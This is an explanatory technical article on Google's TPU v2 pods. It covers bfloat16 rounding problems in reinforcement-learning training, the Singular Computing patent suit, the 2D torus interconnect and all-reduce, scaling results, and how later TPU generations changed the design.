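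By the 2020s bfloat16 had become the usual format for training large language models, on GPUs as well as TPUs. Its low precision caused problems in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Usually one program generates the answers and another computes the updates. Both use the same weights and should assign the same probability to each word, but their results differ because they do the arithmetic in a different order and round differently. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) identifies another cause, which is that one program may round an intermediate result to bfloat16 where the other keeps it in fp32.

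These differences build up over a long answer. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that the mismatch was about 24 times smaller in fp16 than in bfloat16. To test whether this mattered, they picked 1,460 mathematics problems that a small model could solve 20% to 80% of the time, so a sound training method should get close to 100%. In bfloat16, GRPO, a standard method, peaked at 73% in one software framework and 84% in another, then collapsed. The best bfloat16 method, which corrected for the mismatch, reached 95%. Training in fp16 reached 99% without that correction.

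When the model wasn't being trained, its answers were about equally good in either format, so bfloat16 did harm by making the two programs disagree, not by making the model worse. Qi and colleagues don't recommend fp16 for everything. They argue that the range of a model's values is already settled by the time reinforcement learning starts, so bfloat16's extra exponent bits are less useful than they were earlier in training. They expect that very large models could still overflow in fp16.

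*Relax* (2026) found a smaller benefit. Switching a 4-billion-parameter model to fp16 cut the mismatch by a factor of 7.7 and roughly halved the number of steps before rewards turned positive, but final rewards were about the same. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends bfloat16 for reinforcement learning, arguing that gradients there are erratic and loss scaling often fails. That concern is reasonable, but the guide offers no experiment to counter the fp16 results.

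Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, traced a different problem to the same seven bits. The training program keeps its weights in fp32, but after each step it sends a bfloat16 copy to the program that writes the answers. Most updates are too small to change the rounded copy. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model, only 0.4–0.5% of the copied weights changed at each step, and the copy was 50 to 150 steps behind. On 64 logic puzzles, one update raised the score from 0.17 to 0.84 when the copy was in fp32. With a bfloat16 copy, the score was still 0.19 after three updates.

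Their remedy is random rounding, which Google's software engineers had passed over as needing too much computation. A weight of 1.003 becomes 1.0078 38% of the time and 1 otherwise, so its average is still 1.003. This did better than ordinary rounding in 18 of 25 paired runs, about the same in 6 and worse in 1. It works only if the training program also computes its loss on the rounded copy of the weights. Without that, training collapsed in several runs. The models in the paired runs had at most 4 billion parameters, so the benefit for much bigger models is still unclear.

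### Formats with 8 and 4 bits

Chip makers have moved to even fewer bits. Nvidia introduced 8-bit floating-point arithmetic with its H100 GPU in 2022 and 4-bit with the Blackwell generation that followed. Google's seventh TPU generation, Ironwood, also supports 8-bit floating point. The Chinese company DeepSeek did most of the matrix arithmetic for its V3 model, released in December 2024, in 8 bits.

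These formats have too few bits to cover a wide range, so they need scaling factors for blocks of numbers, which brings back some of the work that bfloat16 had removed. They are most attractive for running finished models, where they save memory and energy. Jouppi warned in 2025 that accuracy still matters, since "One mistake in a billion can make the news". bfloat16 remains widely used, and all six open-source reinforcement-learning frameworks that Gao and Gao examined in 2026 send out their weights in it.

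### Singular Computing v. Google

The combination of wide range and low precision also led to a patent suit. Joseph Bates, a computer scientist, had patented processors built from many small arithmetic units with these properties. His company, Singular Computing, sued Google in federal court in Massachusetts in December 2019, alleging that TPU v2 and TPU v3 infringed the patents. One patent claim covered units that accept values at least from 1/65,000 to 65,000 and produce results that are off by at least 0.05% for at least 5% of valid inputs. bfloat16 covers a far wider range, and rounding an fp32 number to bfloat16 can change it by up to 0.4%.

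Google answered that its engineers had designed the chips independently and that earlier work by others made the patents invalid. Google's own DistBelief software couldn't serve as that earlier work because it came after the 2009 application that Bates's patents go back to. The US patent office cancelled some of the claims in 2022 and upheld others. The case went to trial in Boston in January 2024, with Singular asking for up to $1.67 billion. The two companies settled on 24 January, the day set for closing arguments, before the jury could decide whether TPU v2 infringed. They did not disclose the terms.

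## From four-chip boards to a 256-chip pod

The four chips on a TPU v2 board have a total of 64 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory. A full pod of 64 boards has 4 terabytes of this memory and a peak speed of 11.5 petaflops. Its 256 chips form a 16×16 grid, and the machine is 18 feet (5.5 metres) long.

Each board plugs into an ordinary CPU server, called its host. The host fetches training examples from storage over the data centre's network and passes them to the board. Weight changes travel between the chips on a separate network that connects only TPUs. Jouppi recalled that the hosts stood in their own racks and that the boards were narrow enough to fit four on a shelf. Air cooling got the machine into service sooner.

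The 512 "chips" in Google Cloud's documentation are cores. Google Cloud's *TPU v3* shows the same two-to-one ratio, with a pod of 1,024 chips and a largest configuration called v3-2048. Andy Swing, an engineer quoted in Google Cloud's history of the chips, also said the first pod had 256 chips.

### The links between chips

Every chip has four links, one to each neighbour in the grid. Links at the edges wrap round to the opposite side, which makes the grid a 2D torus and puts the farthest chip eight steps away along the row and eight along the column. Each link carries 496 gigabits (62 gigabytes) a second in each direction, so the four together carry 248 gigabytes a second each way. Jouppi's 2025 slides give a higher total than the papers, 2.56 terabits a second per chip instead of 1.98, without an explanation for the difference.

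A router on the chip joins the four links to the two cores. It also forwards data bound for other chips, so the pod needs no separate switches, and the hosts don't handle the traffic. The links and router take up 13% of the chip.

To send data to another chip, a program starts the same kind of DMA transfer that it uses for its own chip's HBM and gives the receiving chip's number. A chip can write to another chip's memory but can't read from it. Jouppi and colleagues explain that this restriction kept the hardware simple and left synchronisation to the software.

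Jouppi compared the design to the Cray T3D, a supercomputer from about 1993 whose processors formed a 3D torus. He said the TPU links were 50 times as fast as Ethernet and cost a tenth as much. They had no layers of network protocol, and many were just traces on a circuit board or short copper cables. He didn't specify the Ethernet speed, but a factor of 50 in bandwidth would imply about 40 or 50 gigabits a second.

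### One training step on 256 chips

All the chips start with the same weights. At each step, the program divides the batch among the $N$ chips, and chip $k$ runs the forward and backward passes on its own share. This gives it a set of weight changes $g_k$. What the model needs is the average over the whole batch:

$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} g_k$$

An operation called an all-reduce adds up the changes and gives every chip the total. Each chip then applies the same update to its copy of the weights, so the copies stay identical.

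If all the chips sent their changes to one collecting chip, its links would be overwhelmed. The usual solution is to arrange the chips in a ring and divide the list of changes into $N$ pieces. At each turn, every chip passes one piece to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers to it. After $N-1$ turns, each chip has the finished total for one piece, and in another $N-1$ turns the finished pieces travel round to everyone. If the full list takes up $D$ bytes, each chip sends

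$$2 \times \frac{N-1}{N} \times D$$

This is never more than $2D$, however many chips there are.

On a torus, the chips can do this along the rows and then along the columns. Each chip sends as much data as before, but 256 chips need 60 turns instead of 510. Half of the data can start with the rows while the other half starts with the columns, and each half can travel in both directions, so each chip can use all four of its links at once.

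Take a model with 100 million weights, whose changes are fp32 numbers of four bytes each. The list is 0.4 gigabytes long, so each chip sends about 0.8 gigabytes:

$$\frac{0.8\text{ GB}}{248\text{ GB/s}} \approx 3\text{ ms} \qquad\qquad \frac{0.8\text{ GB}}{12.5\text{ GB/s}} = 64\text{ ms}$$

The 3 milliseconds are for the four TPU links, and the 64 milliseconds are for a single 100-gigabit connection, which was fast for a server at the time. If the arithmetic in each step takes 30 milliseconds, the chip spends about 90% of its time on arithmetic with the TPU links and about 32% with the single connection. Letting four chips share one host's connection hardly changes the 32%, because the host can add up their changes before it sends anything.

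Both times leave out the delay in starting each transfer, which slows real machines down. They also leave out the time a chip can save by sending the changes for the last layers while it is still working backwards through the earlier ones.

### The comparison with InfiniBand

Google's engineers compared their network with InfiniBand, the usual choice for linking servers in a supercomputer, by bisection bandwidth. This is the rate at which data can cross from one half of a machine to the other when the cut falls in the worst place. A cut through a 16×16 torus breaks each of 16 rows twice, because the rows wrap round, so it crosses 32 links:

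$$32 \times 496\text{ Gbit/s} \approx 15.9\text{ Tbit/s}$$

"A Domain-Specific Supercomputer for Training Deep Neural Networks" compares the pod's bisection bandwidth with that of an InfiniBand switch connecting 64 hosts, each with four chips. With one 100-gigabit-per-second port per host, the switch would have a bisection bandwidth of at most 6.4 terabits a second. The paper concludes that the TPU pod had 2.5 times as much.

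The TPU figure covers traffic in one direction, while the 6.4 terabits a second for the 64 hosts covers both. When the hosts are split into halves, only 32 ports can send from one half to the other, which is 3.2 terabits a second in one direction. Counted that way on both sides, the TPU pod's advantage is about fivefold, so the engineers understated it. But the comparison assumes one port per host, and a buyer willing to pay for more ports and switches could have narrowed the gap.

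### Why synchronous training became practical

When the TPU v2 project began in 2014, large training runs used clusters of CPUs and were asynchronous. Machines called parameter servers stored the weights and added changes to them as they came in. Other machines, called workers, computed those changes. Each worker fetched the current weights, processed its examples, sent its changes and continued without waiting for the other workers.

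This suited shared clusters, where other people's jobs could slow any machine at any moment. If each of 256 machines has a 1% chance of being slow in a given step, at least one will be slow in 92% of steps, and a synchronous program would have to wait for it. But workers that didn't wait often computed changes from out-of-date weights. The connections to the parameter servers also became a bottleneck as the number of workers grew.

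In a TPU pod, the chips are identical, no other job uses their links, and the compiler plans their work in advance. Stragglers are therefore rare, and a fast all-reduce keeps the wait at the end of each step short. The chips exchange weight changes directly, so they don't need parameter servers. Internal studies at Google suggested that synchronous training could beat asynchronous training with the same resources. The engineers called this advantage a fortunate result of building a fast network, which suggests that they hadn't designed the network for it.

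### Batches, lookups and neighbouring racks

Splitting a batch among more chips only helps if the batch is large enough. Shallue and colleagues measured how the number of training steps falls as the batch grows. At first, doubling the batch halves the number of steps. Then each doubling reduces it by less, and eventually a larger batch has no further effect. Citing these experiments, Google's engineers concluded that batches of 256 to 8,192 scale perfectly without losing accuracy, provided that the learning rate and other settings are retuned.

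On a full pod, a batch of 8,192 leaves 32 examples for each chip, or 16 for each core, well below the roughly 77 a core needs to stay busy on fully connected layers. So some models couldn't make good use of 256 chips, even in the range where batches scale perfectly. Image networks can manage with fewer examples because they apply the same weights at many positions in each picture.

Models that rely on embeddings have a different problem. Their lookup tables are spread over many chips, and any chip may need a few rows from any other. In a 16×16 torus, data for a random chip crosses eight links on average, so each chip can sustain only about

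$$\frac{4 \times 62\text{ GB/s}}{8} = 31\text{ GB/s}$$

of such traffic. In the 1,024-chip pod of TPU v3, the average distance is 16 links, and the figure falls to 17.5 gigabytes a second even though each link is slightly faster. An all-reduce doesn't suffer in this way, because chips only ever send to their neighbours.

The direct links also meant that racks in a pod had to stand side by side. A customer or research team that wanted 128 chips needed 128 adjacent idle chips, and Jouppi and colleagues note that larger blocks are much harder to find.

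### How well it scaled

The figure Google quotes most often for these machines, 96–99% of perfect linear scaling, comes from 1,024 TPU v3 chips, not TPU v2. With perfect scaling, 1,024 chips would do 1,024 times the work of one. AlphaZero reached 96%, while an image-recognition model, a translation model and a speech model reached 99%.

The two applications that depend on embeddings, also on 1,024 TPU v3 chips, reached only 40% and, for RankBrain, which helps rank search results, 14%. Norrie and colleagues reported that a newer, larger version of the other model reached 67%, partly through better software.

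Scaling results also depend on what is included in the measured time. Ying and colleagues reached 77% of perfect scaling for the image network ResNet-50 on 1,024 TPU v3 chips, while Google's MLPerf entry with the same network and number of chips reached 52%. MLPerf includes the time spent checking the model's accuracy and requires a check every four passes through the data, far more often than a developer normally would do one. Under those rules, Nvidia's cluster of 1,536 Volta GPUs reached 41%. Google's engineers attributed the better scaling of their internal image model to its dataset, which is much larger than the fairly small public one used to train ResNet-50.

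Dense models, which mostly need all-reduces, probably scaled at least as well on TPU v2, because the pod had a quarter as many chips and each chip did less arithmetic for every byte its links could carry. The translation model in Google's 2017 announcement trained in an afternoon on 32 TPU v2 chips, but Google gave no time for one chip or for a full pod, so the result doesn't test this inference.

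### AlphaZero against the Green500

Google's engineers compared the energy efficiency of TPU pods running AlphaZero with that of conventional supercomputers running Linpack, the linear-equation benchmark used for the Top500 ranking. Per watt, the TPU pods did 5 to 10 times as many operations as the leader of the Green500, which ranks supercomputers by energy efficiency, and 24 to 44 times as many as Tianhe, the fourth-fastest machine on the Top500. The higher figures are for TPU v3, so the lower ones must be for TPU v2. The Green500 leader, Nvidia's DGX SaturnV Volta, reached 15.1 gigaflops per watt according to TOP500's *Green500 List for June 2019*. Five times that gives about 75 gigaflops per watt for TPU v2.

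The engineers called the comparison imperfect, which understates its weakness. Linpack uses 64-bit numbers, while the TPUs multiplied 16-bit ones. A 64-bit multiplier handles 53 significant bits against bfloat16's 8, so by the square rule for multipliers it needs about 44 times the energy. The difference in precision alone could explain a fivefold lead. SaturnV uses Volta GPUs, which did slightly more work per watt than TPU v2 when both chips multiplied 16-bit numbers.

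In the TPUs' favour, AlphaZero is a real application, whereas operators choose the size of a Linpack problem to keep their machine busy. The TPU v3 pod ran AlphaZero at 70% of its peak speed, which is a good result for any large machine and better evidence for the design than the energy ratio.

### What people trained on it

AlphaZero used both TPU generations that existed in 2017. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), 5,000 first-generation TPUs generated self-play games, which only requires inference, and 64 second-generation TPUs trained the networks on those games. Training took 700,000 steps with batches of 4,096 positions. The 64 second-generation TPUs were a quarter of a pod if "TPU" here means a chip, or a full pod if it means a four-chip board.

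A lot of later work on text built on BERT, Google's 2018 language model. *BERT* (2018) reports training the smaller version on 16 chips and the larger on 64, for four days each. The memory size suggests that these were TPU v2 chips. *Demystifying BERT* (2021) describes the units that trained the larger version as having four chips and 64 gigabytes of memory, or 16 gigabytes per chip, whereas a TPU v3 chip has 32.

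BERT's batches contained 256 sequences, or four per chip for the larger version. Four were enough to keep the matrix unit busy because each sequence had 128 to 512 tokens (words or parts of words), and the unit processes every token as a separate row of input. Training took a million steps over four days, or about 0.35 seconds per step. The larger BERT has about 340 million weights, so by the same idealized calculation as before, its all-reduce would take about 11 milliseconds, or 3% of the step. Over one 100-gigabit connection, it would take more than 200 milliseconds.

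Both of these models fitted on a single chip, but a model with 5 billion weights is too large, because its weights alone take up 20 gigabytes in fp32. *Mesh-TensorFlow* (Shazeer, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) introduced a language for splitting such models. The programmer treats the processors as a grid and chooses which dimension of each array to divide along which dimension of the grid. For instance, the programmer might divide the batch across the rows of the grid and the weights across the columns. With 16 columns, each core would store 1.25 gigabytes of weights instead of 20.

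Shazeer and colleagues used up to 512 cores to train versions of the translation model Transformer with up to 5 billion weights, and beat the best published results in English-to-French translation and on a standard language-modelling test. A full TPU v2 pod has 512 cores, but so does a quarter of a TPU v3 pod, so the core count alone doesn't show which generation they used.

### What later pods kept and changed

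| | TPU v2 | TPU v3 | TPU v4 | Ironwood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2017 | 2018 | 2021 | 2025 |
| Chips per pod | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 9,216 |
| Torus | 2D | 2D | 3D | 3D |
| Links per chip | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Speed per link, each way (GB/s) | 62 | 70 | 50 | 100 |
| Bisection bandwidth (GB/s) | 1,984 | 4,480 | 25,600 | 76,800 |
| Cooling | Air | Liquid | Liquid | Liquid |

TPU v3 kept the flat grid but made it four times as large and used optical cables for the wraparound links. Google later joined 4,096 TPU v3 chips into one machine for an MLPerf round, with a peak of over 430 petaflops according to Google Cloud. But a 2D torus gets worse at carrying traffic between distant chips as it grows. TPU v4 added a third dimension, which needs two more links per chip. With 4,096 chips in a 64×64 grid, each chip could have sustained about 6 gigabytes a second of traffic to random chips. In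 three dimensions, each can sustain 25, not far below the 31 of TPU v2, whose pod had only a sixteenth as many chips.

TPU v4 also removed the need for a job's chips to be neighbours. Its basic unit is a cube of 4×4×4 chips, which fits in one rack with its hosts. Cables inside the rack are electrical, but the links on the cube's faces go to optical circuit switches, in which tiny mirrors direct light from one fibre to another. A job that needs 128 chips can use any two cubes in the pod, and if a cube fails, the switches can replace it with a spare. Google could also put each rack to work as soon as it was ready, whereas a TPU v3 pod was unusable until technicians had installed and tested all 1,024 chips and every cable.

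Every training TPU up to Ironwood has also kept the 2017 design's four chips to a board and router on each chip, according to Jouppi and colleagues. Synchronous training is no longer limited to a single pod. Google trained Gemini 2.5 this way on several 8,960-chip pods of TPU v5p in more than one data centre, and 93% of the running time went into useful progress.

In April 2026 Google announced two chips for its eighth generation. The training chip, TPU 8t, keeps the 3D torus and extends it to 9,600 chips. Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* reports two petabytes of shared memory and 121 exaflops (121,000 petaflops) for the system. That speed is for 4-bit numbers, so it isn't directly comparable with TPU v2's 11.5 petaflops in bfloat16. Another network, called Virgo, can connect more than 134,000 of the chips.

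The other chip, TPU 8i, which Google designed mainly for running models, does not use a torus. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) explains that many current models send each token to the chips holding the parts of the network it needs, so any chip may have to send data to any other. The same kind of traffic made embeddings scale badly. In a 3D torus of 1,024 chips, the longest route crosses 16 links, the same as in TPU v2's pod of 256. TPU 8i connects its boards in fully linked groups, which cuts the longest route to seven links.
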